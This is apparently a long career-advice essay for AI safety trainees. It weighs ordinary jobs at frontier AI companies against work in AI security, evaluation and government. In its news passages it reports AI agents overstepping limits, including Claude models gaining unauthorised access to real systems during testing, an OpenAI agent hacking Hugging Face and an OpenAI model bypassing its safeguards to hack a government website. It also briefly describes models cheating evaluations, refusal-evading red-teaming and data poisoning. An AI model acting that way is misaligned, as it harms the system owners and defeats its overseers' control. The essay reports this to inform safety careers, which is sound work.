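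Shlegeris was writing about people who are free to spend their working time on safety, which a product engineer is not. One expert in *Anonymous advice*, who broadly supported taking capabilities roles, thought employees should spend at least 95% of their time doing their job well, because criticism carries more weight from a high performer. That leaves at most two hours of a 40-hour week for everything else. Another expert supported taking a capabilities role to learn, with precautions, but supported taking one to lobby for safety only if the role was very senior. 80,000 Hours likewise says influencing the company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job, though it can be a bonus.

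Some of the argument still applies to ordinary jobs. If the ten can only introduce safeguards that nobody objects to, they would benefit from colleagues on other teams who will accept a slower process. An engineer who understands why a model needs monitoring might accept the extra work, persuade her manager to do the same and tell the safety team about a problem it would otherwise miss. One of the 11 experts similarly said that people in other fields will eventually have to put safety ideas into practice. Such influence is modest and hard to measure, but it is the most realistic kind for a junior employee. It would matter most at a company with few safety staff. Shlegeris does not apply his argument to Anthropic, because he expects that many people there will already be trying to implement reasonable safeguards.

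Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic apply less easily to an ordinary job. Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the funder Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He thought his background especially suited this work, and he wanted to see first-hand the pressures he had been writing about. He joined even though he gives the technology a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and believes a wiser world would not allow any of them to try.

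Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway. He thinks the world is probably better with Anthropic than without it, but he doesn't treat that as decisive. The deciding question for him is whether his own work there would do good, and he knows people doing valuable safety work at companies he considers much more likely to be harmful. That reasoning suits a safety role, which can do good even at a harmful company. But someone who sells subscriptions or makes the model faster affects the world mostly through the company's success. Unlike Carlsmith, they can't set aside the question of whether the company is good for the world, and he is not as sure of the answer as he would like to be.

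Carlsmith also had protections that a first-time employee is unlikely to get. He had already published his main views on AI, so he can check himself against them later. Before he joined, he agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely on most subjects as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He planned to keep his finances comfortable enough to leave even if his Anthropic shares lost value. A junior engineer could write down her views before starting and manage her finances the same way, but she has little power to negotiate over what she may publish. The part of his case that applies best to her is that she would learn a great deal.

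### Whether people move into safety teams

The hope of transferring later is the most testable part of the case. The best evidence for it so far is from 2026, and all of it comes from Anthropic. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August 2026, responded to incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported, based on this post, that Anthropic was seconding 150 product engineers to focus mainly on security. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* gave the same number but described an earlier company-wide push, in which Anthropic temporarily moved the engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

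Both descriptions suggest a temporary assignment, and only the part of the work that protects model weights would clearly count as a safety role. The example of the 150 engineers shows that a company can move product staff quickly when it wants to, but not that those engineers changed careers.

The moves later in the year are closer to what trainees hope for. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported on 1 December that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the reinforcement learning, pre-training (the main stage of training) and inference (running the model for users) teams. The first two teams build more powerful models, so people who left them moved from capabilities to safety. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders. Entrepreneur's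 *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also describes this larger group as technical staff.

If the groups don't overlap, well over 250 people moved during the year, at least temporarily. That would be more than a tenth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, or a smaller share if the company kept growing. These moves show that an engineer with no safety post can be useful to a safety team, even if she works on capabilities. They also fit what employers told MATS about filling safety jobs with their own engineers.

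These examples don't show how likely a trainee is to succeed if she joins a product team and plans to transfer. To estimate that, someone would have to count how many of the people who joined ordinary teams hoping to move had done so a few years later. The reports cover only people who moved, so they leave out anyone who was refused, stopped asking or resigned. They also don't include how many of those who moved had volunteered or had any safety training. Individual success stories have the same problem, because a product engineer who moved into alignment is more likely to be invited to give career advice than one who is still waiting.

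These moves are also a limited guide because of how they came about. Anthropic's management decided when to make them and presumably chose people with the skills the projects needed. A recent graduate might not have been chosen, especially where the company wanted experienced team leaders. Anthropic also emphasises safety more than most of its competitors, so an employee elsewhere might wait much longer for such an opportunity. A company that reassigns staff in an emergency can also move them back afterwards.

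A trainee with an offer could ask how many people from the team have moved to safety work in the past two years, whether they asked to move, and whether they are still there. She could also ask whether her manager can block a transfer. If the recruiter suggested the job after turning her down for the safety team, she could ask that team what she would need to do to be hired later. A specific answer from someone who makes hiring decisions would be much better evidence than a general assurance that people often change teams.

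## The case against ordinary jobs at frontier AI companies

Critics of these jobs object to the work an employee does before joining a safety team, so a good chance of joining one later would not satisfy them. They argue that most jobs at a frontier AI company help it build more powerful models sooner, and that faster progress leaves less time to learn how to make those models safe. On this view, anyone who takes such a job adds a little to the danger. 80,000 Hours finds the argument "very powerful" but not always decisive, and there are serious objections to both of its premises.

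### Do most jobs speed the company up?

Some ordinary jobs at frontier AI companies clearly speed up AI development. An engineer who makes it cheaper to train a large model helps the company build the next one sooner. Other jobs speed it up indirectly, because a better app or a successful sales team brings in revenue and investment that the company can spend on research.

The size of the effect varies a lot. The expert in the 80,000 Hours survey who warned against making large models more efficient to train expects less effect from work that only suits today's hardware or closely resembles what others are already doing. An impressive result can also speed up AI development indirectly by persuading other companies to spend more on large models.

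Work that helps one AI company may also set back its rivals somewhat, because they compete for the same chips, engineers and investors. A salesperson who wins a customer from a rival, for example, has mostly moved money around within the industry. But progress at one company can also speed up others through competitive pressure, leaks or publications. 80,000 Hours mentions both effects without estimating either. The setback to rivals probably matters more in sales, and the speed-up matters more in research, so the premise would be strong for capabilities roles and rather weak for many product roles.

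### Does speed make AI more dangerous?

The best reason to think that speeding up AI progress is harmful is that some safety work may be impossible to hurry. One expert in the 80,000 Hours survey imagines a problem that takes 20 years to solve without human-level AI to study, and 10 years with it. Suppose humanity must solve the problem within five years of building such an AI to survive. Researchers could do half of the work in those five years, so they would need to have spent ten years on the other half before the AI arrived. Faster progress gives them less time for that.

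AI companies themselves increasingly accept this premise. In June 2026 Anthropic published a paper on AI systems that help to build their successors. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described a weaker demand, for a verifiable way to pause globally. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that by mid-September the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI had urged a slower pace, though they disagreed about how to bring it about. An executive who wants the whole industry to slow down can still want his own company to keep up with its rivals until it does.

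One objection is that slowing AI research could create a *hardware overhang*, a large stock of unused computing power. If research slows for five years while factories keep making chips, whoever then discovers how to build very powerful AI can run it on that stock immediately, and its abilities may grow too quickly for anyone to adapt. Faster progress now would use up some of the stock and give society and safety researchers more time with models that are nearly as powerful but not yet as dangerous.

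The overhang argument has some force, but chip production responds to demand, so training larger models leads factories to make more chips. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI has made a version of the overhang argument while its chief executive, Sam Altman, pursued large computing ventures that would add to the overhang. One expert who takes the benefit seriously points out that not all safety research needs the most capable models. The overhang argument might justify research on better methods, but not a product role whose main effect is to pay for more chips.

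Another objection is that the most careful company should lead the field so that it can study the newest models, warn credibly of dangers and set standards for others. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy on the safeguards its stronger models would need seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. If a company must stay at the frontier to have this influence, helping it in almost any job could make the world safer.

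Taking an ordinary job at a frontier AI company for the sake of safety requires a lot of trust in that company. Sceptics point out that OpenAI's founders distrusted Google DeepMind, that Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI, and that each new company intensified the competition. Even Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic making crippling commercial sacrifices for safety. He also admits that comparing the world with one without Anthropic requires considering what its staff would be doing instead.

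Anthropic's use of computing power gives some idea of what it would do more of if it grew. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research and development went to safety work. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power, so the figure may understate its effort on safety.

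### People who refuse outright

Several software engineers have asked one essayist whether to take jobs at frontier companies, and the answer is always no. The essayist thinks even safety roles are usually a mistake, because most safety work at these companies helps them keep building more powerful models or gives them an excuse to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common example, since it made chatbots much easier to sell. The essayist also rejects the argument that these jobs build career capital, because anyone a frontier company would hire for machine-learning research can probably already do good research elsewhere, and the companies offer few opportunities for direct mentoring.

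That last point is less convincing for an unplaced trainee, who may well be good enough for a safety organisation that has nobody free to supervise her. The essayist recommends policy work and several research nonprofits instead, but she may already have applied to them.

Another critic objected to job listings at OpenAI and Anthropic on the 80,000 Hours job board. The jobs included IT support, product management and prompt engineering, and 80,000 Hours presented them as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems. The critic thought these jobs mainly helped the companies grow, and feared that applicants would assume they made AI safer. 80,000 Hours removed one listing, for a software engineer, and kept most of the others. In its current review, 80,000 Hours concedes much of the criticism by advising most readers to avoid jobs like these.

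People who replied to the critic mainly defended safety roles, but some of their arguments also apply to ordinary jobs. They thought capabilities researchers would take the risks more seriously if they had lunch every day with a worried colleague. They also pointed out that only employees can blow the whistle. The critic accepted that whistleblowing could justify working there, but asked when anyone would do it. The essayist who always says no expects whistleblowing to be hard, because companies reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. A junior product engineer might never see anything worth reporting.

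An employee doesn't need secret information to resign publicly. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and Ghaffary reports that his departure added to public anxiety about AI. Few resignations get that much attention, so the chance to resign publicly is a poor reason to take a job at a frontier AI company.

### How much difference one more worker makes

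Even if both premises are true, one employee's contribution may be tiny. One expert in the 80,000 Hours survey estimated that adding a researcher to the roughly 6,000 conference authors would be an increase of 1/6,000. If everyone contributes equally and progress is proportional to the number of people, a year of that researcher's work would bring powerful AI forward by 1/6,000 of a year, or about an hour and a half.

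Everyone who works on safety loses that hour and a half. Suppose there are 600 of them. Together they lose 600/6,000 of a year, or about five weeks of one researcher's time. If an engineer spent two years in capabilities, the field would then lose about ten weeks of work. She could easily make up for that if the job made her a better safety researcher for years afterwards.

If her work matters ten times as much as a typical author's, which is possible at a company with unusual amounts of computing power, the field loses a full year of one researcher's time for each year she works. Another expert thinks capabilities work can do good if it builds trust between large companies, but makes an exception for a stroke of genius that brings powerful AI six months closer. The expert suggests that the employee could keep such an idea to herself. If she has a one-in-1,000 chance of having one and sharing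 it, the expected speed-up from that alone is over four hours, three times the effect of an average author's year.

The calculation also treats researchers' hours as interchangeable, but some problems may take a fixed number of years however many people work on them, and governments need time to pass laws. Dividing by 6,000 makes one person's share of the harm small only relative to the whole industry's. If the industry has a serious chance of causing human extinction, 1/6,000 of the responsibility is still a great deal for one person. Her share of the harm should be compared with the good she could do by other means, which may also be small because she is one person among many.

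### If the company would hire someone else

These estimates assume that nobody does the work if she declines the job, but there are usually other applicants. If the runner-up would do 90% as well, her refusal removes only 10% of the work. In the example with 600 safety researchers, the harm from her taking the job for a year falls from about five weeks of one researcher's time to half a week.

80,000 Hours gives little weight to the argument that someone else would take the job anyway. Getting the offer suggests that a trainee would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that companies cannot find enough good people. According to Fortune (2024), experienced AI researchers and engineers had reportedly received pay packages of up to $10 million, which would make little sense if the next candidate were almost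 as good. Few recent trainees receive offers like that, though.

If the company can't find anyone suitable, it may leave the post empty, and then her refusal removes all of the work. She won't usually know what would happen, but she can estimate how likely an empty post is. This table shows the share of her work that she can expect a refusal to remove:

| Chance that the post stays empty | Runner-up 90% as good | Runner-up 70% as good |
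|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 28% | 44% |
| 50% | 55% | 65% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the runner-up is 90% as good, even a one-in-five chance of an empty post nearly triples the effect of refusing.

The trainee's refusal also affects the employer the runner-up leaves. Suppose he leaves another frontier company, which replaces him with someone from outside the industry who is 90% as good. The first company loses 10% of the work the trainee would have done and the second loses another 9%, so her refusal removes 19% in total. But if he leaves a safety organisation, her refusal means the field loses some safety work.

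One expert in the 80,000 Hours survey argues that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both slows AI down and speeds up the work of making it safe. An unplaced trainee can't count on the second benefit, because turning down a job at a frontier AI company doesn't get her a safety role.

80,000 Hours considers replaceability too hard to model to be an important factor. The difficulty is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but ignoring replaceability means assuming that a post would stay empty if the candidate turned it down, which is unrealistic. For a junior product role with many qualified applicants, the share of the hire's work that would not otherwise get done is probably much nearer 10% than 100%. It could be far higher for a specialist who knows how to speed up training.

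### What changes when AI writes the code

All these estimates treat AI progress as the work of people, which is less and less accurate. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, and a typical engineer that quarter merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat too high.

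Raj reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

If everyone's output has quadrupled, one more engineer contributes the same share of the total as before. A year of her work still brings powerful AI forward by the same fraction of a year, so the poll doesn't imply that she now speeds AI up four times as much. Her share changes only if AI helps some people more than others, or does the work without them.

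AI agents seem to be making some employees harder to replace and others easier to replace. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust, and it expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it. A researcher with excellent judgement can therefore direct much more work than before and is harder to replace. But a junior engineer who mainly carries out other people's plans may be competing with AI agents. About 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. If agents would do 95% of her work anyway, the company loses only 5% of it when she refuses the job. Taking the job is then less harmful, but it is also weaker evidence that she can do difficult work herself.

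Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling of its pace, despite the huge increase in code. Presumably other things, such as computing power and human judgement, limit its speed. Hiring 1% more engineers would then speed it up by less than 1%, so the estimate of an hour and a half is probably too high for a junior engineer who only adds code. It could be too low for someone who removes one of those limits or improves the AI tools that everyone else uses to build the next model.

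### Taking part in harmful work

Another objection is that people should not do seriously harmful work themselves, even if someone else would do it just as well in their place. 80,000 Hours calls the common-sense moral case for this view strong.

People had a similar argument about banking jobs long before they had it about AI. The philosopher William MacAskill had written about choosing a career by the difference it makes, including earning to give. A critic writing for the Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute at Oxford, asked why he did not count the harm done by some lucrative jobs as a reason to avoid them. The critic's explanation was replaceability, the idea that if someone else would take the job and do the same damage, that damage is not a reason to turn it down.

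Many people would not accept that reasoning elsewhere. Someone who drives a getaway car shares the blame for the robbery even if the gang had another driver ready. Many ethicists also give more weight to causing harm than to doing an equal amount of good. A post from the Petrie-Flom Center (2013), a health-law centre at Harvard, gives the example of a bombing raid that saves 101 civilians but kills 100 others as a side effect. The one extra life saved doesn't seem to justify the raid. By the same reasoning, a trainee can't justify a harmful job because her later safety work would do slightly more good than the job does harm.

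80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* gives rough figures for how much benefit would justify doing harm. 80,000 Hours' impression of the philosophical literature is that many people would accept serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times larger. Those who care mostly about consequences might accept 10 times, while those who put more weight on moral rules might want more than 1,000. If the harm is a side effect, benefits two to five times larger might be enough. Using these figures requires knowing how large the harms and benefits are, and nobody knows that for a job at an AI company.

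The harm from a capabilities role is a side effect, since the engineer would learn just as much if her work didn't bring powerful AI closer. That favours the lower figures. But most of the people she puts at risk have never agreed to that risk. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk on everyone alive. 80,000 Hours thinks it is probably best to turn down a job that harms people without their consent, unless the benefits are at least 100 times the harms, though it allows exceptions.

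Someone who cares only about consequences may also have reasons to refuse. A harmful job can damage her reputation and character and encourage others to take similar jobs. 80,000 Hours counts these as harms even when someone else would have done the work. One expert in its survey thinks that conscientious people who work on capabilities undermine the example set by those who refuse.

Carlsmith accepts that, to a first approximation, an employee strengthens the company's effect, whether good or bad. He makes an exception for people whose own work does enough good, but few ordinary engineers will qualify.

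Refusal may also achieve more if many people refuse for the same reason. If one trainee declines, the company may hire a runner-up who is 90% as good. If the runner-up and the next few candidates also decline, the company has to hire someone much weaker or leave the post empty. The effect then depends on how many of the company's best applicants share the trainee's objection.

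## Moving into AI security, evaluation or government

A trainee who turns down an ordinary job at a frontier AI company could earn a living in security, evaluation or government without helping anyone build stronger models. She would still use much of what she learned on her fellowship. She could also apply to regulators, ministries, research institutes and security firms, as well as to small nonprofits that have nobody free to supervise her. Many of these jobs are safety roles in the full sense, so a trainee who gets one has been placed, even if nobody calls her work alignment.

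### What trainees lack for security work

Most of the worst outcomes from advanced AI would start with a security failure, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a guide to careers in the field. It recommends work on these problems:

- Outside attacks: keeping thieves away from model weights, and checking that nobody has *poisoned* the training data by slipping in examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour.
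- AI control: assuming that a model may work against its owners, and limiting the damage it could do.
- Verification: proving that a company or country is keeping to agreed limits, for example with chips that can report their location and show signs of tampering.

Alignment trainees start with useful knowledge of models but usually have much less experience with the systems around them. They probably know how further training can remove a model's safeguards, and those who attended ARENA have written tests of what models can do. But someone who protects a model's weights has to know which machines can reach them and how an intruder could get to those machines from an employee's laptop. During a break-in, they may also have to lock the intruder out without destroying the evidence. Verification often requires knowledge of chips and cryptography, which few alignment courses teach.

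80,000 Hours thinks AI knowledge is easier to acquire than security skill. AI knowledge is mostly conceptual and people can teach it to themselves, whereas most people need years of practice to think like an attacker. The shortage of security staff is worst in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and for people who combine long security experience with a real understanding of AI models. So the shortage is mainly a reason for experienced security engineers to move into AI, and is much less encouraging for a trainee who has never worked in security.

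For some jobs, the gap may take about a year to close. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the federal government's AI testing centre, advertised for people to study attacks on AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). It asked for 52 weeks of specialised experience equivalent to a set federal grade, and did not accept a degree as a substitute. Applicants could qualify without security experience if they had built software to train or evaluate AI models, or had done research in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI.

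NIST also counts unpaid work. If it accepted MATS research as work at the right level, a fellow who did 12 weeks and a 12-month extension would have more than 52 weeks of experience, while one who did ten weeks and a six-month extension would have about 36.

Learning to protect model weights from a foreign intelligence service would take longer, probably several years. 80,000 Hours advises people early in their careers to quickly become expert in one narrow subject, such as a single technique in AI control or one way of verifying hardware. This is good advice for an unplaced trainee, because she can learn a narrow subject in months and it may build on her fellowship project. Its suggestion to join a leading fellowship such as MATS or SPAR is less useful to someone who has just finished one.

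Lack of supervision is a problem here too. 80,000 Hours warns that people in AI security may get little feedback because their colleagues have no security background. An experienced engineer can cope with that, but a beginner would have nobody to catch her mistakes. She might learn faster on the security team of a bank or a cloud company.

A job in AI security may do little about AI risk. 80,000 Hours concedes that many of these jobs are conventional security work with AI tools, which is useful but much less neglected than preventing catastrophes. But if AI makes attacks easier, conventional security work also protects people from harm by AI. On 22 October 2026, for example, governments and companies took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

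Still, one more defender among so many adds little, so the job's main value for safety is probably what she learns there. It compares well with a product role at a frontier company, because security skills are scarcer in the safety field and the work doesn't bring powerful AI sooner. As with the product role, though, she has to return to safety work for the field to benefit from what she learned.

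Moving into AI security may not mean accepting low pay. In the summer of 2026 Apollo Research, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, offered a security researcher $214,000 to $280,000 in San Francisco, or £144,000 to £189,000 in London. The job involved attacking Apollo's own software, including the sandboxes (sealed-off environments) where it runs AI agents, and then building defences.

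### What evaluators do

Evaluation is a closer match for most technical trainees. An evaluator tries to find out what a model can do, or whether its safeguards hold. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network. The team builds a practice network with known weaknesses, gives the model a hacker's tools and runs it many times. If the model never gets in, a pass-or-fail score wouldn't show how close it came, so the team also needs a way to score partial progress. It also has to check for cheating, since a model may find the answer in a file the testers left within reach.

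Much of this is the daily work of the US government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes a team that develops ways to measure partial progress on hard tasks, compares how much different models cost to run and builds the software for large, quick evaluations. The team also writes briefings for officials. A trainee who enjoys research may therefore spend much of her week on engineering and memos.

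The UK AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* job advertisement describes a group that attacks AI safeguards. Its staff write programs that automatically search for ways round a model's refusals. They also test whether poisoned data can give a model a hidden behaviour, and are interested in detecting misuse spread over several conversations. They send their findings to AI companies and governments. Research scientists choose the questions and design the experiments, while research engineers make them run reliably on a large scale. Staff can move between the two roles.

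METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete by itself, based on the time a skilled person would need. Work like this involves writing tasks with clear answers and finding out how long people take to do them. A trainee who has built even one small evaluation can show an employer work very similar to the job.

Evaluation experience may also help her later. MATS heard in its interviews that frontier companies will consider outsiders for safety research if they have specific expertise, such as in evaluating language models.

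Some evaluation jobs are not safety roles. In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's tasks include assessing international competition in AI and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. One CAISSI team studies, among other things, how much AI raises productivity. A trainee who tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has a safety role there, but a colleague who measures office productivity probably does not.

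### Whether evaluators are independent enough

Evaluators often depend on the companies whose models they test. A company may be able to refuse access, allow too little time for testing or withhold details of how it trained a model. Companies work with CAISI voluntarily. The UK institute advertises its access to unreleased models as a reason to work there, and its technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An evaluator who hopes to join one of these companies might also hesitate to embarrass it.

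This matters most when a result would delay a release. Companies have their own reasons to want to hear about flaws they can fix, and the UK team says it has found vulnerabilities and worked with the companies to reduce them. A finding that a model is too dangerous to sell would strain the relationship much more.

The European Commission's AI Office has more power. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, and since August 2026, companies have had to answer its requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described these powers in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office can fine companies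 for incorrect or misleading answers and carry out its own evaluation if the information is insufficient.

A government evaluator may be independent of AI companies but still depend on politicians. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported that CAISSI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. For now, people who join it can't count on the public seeing their work. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre influence and perhaps money.

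### Getting into government

Citizenship and residence rules at government employers can exclude a well-qualified trainee before anyone looks at her research. The table below summarises conditions at the three bodies. Its sources are the UK red-team advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, NIST's careers page and early 2026 agent-security post, and the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The US pay comes from a job-site copy of NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security*.

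| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Almost any for technical posts; civil service rules for others | US citizens only | EU citizens only |
| Checks and tests | Criminal record and basic security check; higher clearance for some posts | Drug test and financial disclosure | EU multiple-choice test; working knowledge of a second EU language |
| Pay | £65,000–£145,000 for most red-team offers | $121,785–$197,200 | Set by staff grade |
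| Experience | Red team open to juniors | At least one year | No set minimum for technology specialists |

The UK has the most open rules for technical trainees from abroad, because the institute can sponsor their visas. But for its red team, the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. A trainee who arrived for a ten-week fellowship would not have lived there long enough.

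The highest clearance level, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten years or more of UK residence. In spring 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre in London, required eligibility for it in its *AI Security Research Engineer* post, which would rule out almost every recent arrival. The job paid £45,505 to £51,241, well below the lowest salary on the red team.

Pay at the UK institute depends heavily on seniority. The lowest level pays £65,000 to £75,000, about half the minimum Apollo offered in London. Apollo was looking for someone who could take a security problem from discovery to repair, so the institute's middle levels, at £105,000 to £135,000, may be a fairer comparison. The government also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension, which is worth about £11,500 a year at the lowest level. In the United States, the top of NIST's range was slightly below the $200,000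 minimum Anthropic offered risk analysts.

NIST used direct hire, a faster process than usual, for the agent-security post, which let it pass every qualified applicant to the hiring manager without ranking them. It read only the first two pages of a CV. NIST also warned that new employees might have to serve a one-year trial, after which they would lose the job unless the agency certified that keeping them served the public interest. For people seeking other ways to work with the centre, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researcher arrangements, and one team takes part in a research associateship programme with application rounds in February and August.

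Applying to the EU AI Office involves more waiting. Candidates register in an EU recruitment database and separately express an interest in the office. When a post becomes vacant, the Commission searches for the best matches and may invite them to a test or an interview, but passing the test does not guarantee a job. The first contract lasts a year, and the Commission can extend it to a total of six years. The skills it wants from technology specialists include interpretability, alignment, model evaluations and red-teaming, which are also common subjects in safety fellowships.

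Governance trainees mostly lack experience inside government. Employers told MATS that a policy project done in isolation was worth far less than a placement in a congressional office or an agency. Staff there have to explain technical matters to people without that training, work with those who disagree and accept partial victories. A technical post in government would teach a trainee some of these skills while she did work she already understood.

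Some trainees move into these fields, and MATS and Pivotal both have alumni in government, but the published figures show little about how common these moves are. If programmes published separate totals for security, evaluation and government, applicants could see how realistic each route was.

### How demand grew in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 made testing and security more urgent. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, days before the EU gained its new powers over frontier models on 2 August. Anthropic's models were also involved in break-ins during testing. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics.

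The British government responded on 24 October by announcing another £120 million for its AI Security Institute. ABC News puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's, so the increase is larger than the UK institute's annual budget of roughly $80 million. A large share of the new money may go to computing power, but the institute can also be expected to hire.

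In Brussels, the demand for staff comes from the law. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered safety, security and independent outside evaluations, and the office needs people to read the answers. Stan gives the evaluation unit 36 staff, while Virkkunen counted more than 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The two counts may include different people.

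The Commission expects to hire about 40 contract staff during 2027 to strengthen enforcement, if the budget allows. That could almost double the present team, but the new posts include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, and the Commission will divide them mainly between two units. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also describes criticism of the Commission's slow enforcement and limited resources. These complaints may lead to more jobs, but trainees can't apply for them yet.

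Private evaluators may gain work too. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. Annual audits would be a steadier source of work than a pledge, because they wouldn't depend on AI being in the news. Auditors would need to hire and train people before 2028. But if the audits cover only the largest developers, a few firms could do all of them, and those firms might prefer auditing experience to alignment training.

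In the United States, by contrast, the government's AI testing centre, CAISSI, has stopped hiring, at least for now. In early 2026 NIST was recruiting for several CAISSI teams, citing a "severe shortage of candidates", but by 30 September none of the centre's six teams was hiring. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Alarm about AI does not guarantee new government jobs, even in the country with most of the frontier companies.

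### Vacancies for juniors

The UK's AI Security Institute advertised steadily from June to September. Applications closed on 7 June for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* in model transparency, on 21 June for a *Research Engineer* in societal impacts, and on 19 July for a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*. The red team stopped taking applications on 30 September. According to its careers page on 23 November, the institute had no open technical roles, although the page also listed a workplace technology engineer. The extra £120 million had not yet led to a visible round of hiring.

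The EU call closed on 8 September, so a trainee who began looking in late November would have found very little at any of the three government bodies. She would have done better to prepare for the next round by registering in the EU database, checking which clearances she could get and finishing a piece of work to show. The Commission's call covers hiring throughout 2027, and people who applied in time may hear nothing for months.

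The red-team post was the most promising for a recent trainee. The institute said it was open to junior applicants and that no one had to meet every example on its list of desirable experience. The list included hands-on research with language models, which most technical fellows have done, and peer-reviewed papers at leading conferences, which many lack. Candidates could face an initial assessment, a technical test and four interviews or calls.

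Other openings suited juniors less well. The AI Security Institute's *Staff/Principal Security Engineer, Trust & Risk* was a senior post, judging by its title. The Alan Turing Institute offered £45,505 to £51,465 for work in a government AI security laboratory, and advertised a fixed-term post on protecting critical national infrastructure. The laboratory salary suggests that the Turing Institute might accept less experience, though the vetting rules could still exclude many trainees.

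The AI Office may have become easier for junior technical applicants to enter. A 2024 call, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*, required a master's degree and at least a year of experience. The 2026 call sets no minimum years of experience for technology specialists, though it does for lawyers and paralegals. It has only about 40 posts across all four profiles, so experienced applicants may still take most of them.

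These jobs are therefore unlikely to be an easy second choice for someone who could not get a research post. The best evaluation jobs are research posts and attract the same applicants. NIST's "severe shortage" was of people with at least a year of specialised experience, so a beginner can't infer much from it about her own chances. Security employers may be keener to hire, but mainly people who have already worked in security.

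The restrictions that shut out some trainees help others by reducing competition. A software engineer who is an EU citizen, speaks two of its languages and has finished a safety fellowship can apply for EU jobs in Brussels without competing against the many fellows from Britain, India or the United States. Someone who has lived in Britain for ten years has a similar advantage for posts that need the highest clearance. These trainees may have better odds of getting a government job than of succeeding in another round of applications to nonprofits that hire from anywhere.

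## Doctorates, independent research and further fellowships

A trainee who finds no safety post can continue doing research. She can start a doctorate, live on a grant, join another fellowship, or take an ordinary job and do safety work in the evenings. A doctorate takes the longest, so choosing one depends most on when she expects powerful AI to arrive.

### Why people recommend a doctorate

The main argument for a doctorate in machine learning is that it teaches people to choose research problems. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argue in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that AI safety is short of *research leads*, people who can develop their own research agenda and supervise others on it. Testing one idea can take six months. A good supervisor can often tell a student straight away that an idea will fail, and why, so the student learns from many more ideas than she could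 test herself. Research engineers are quicker than doctoral students to learn how to run experiments, but they usually work on somebody else's ideas.

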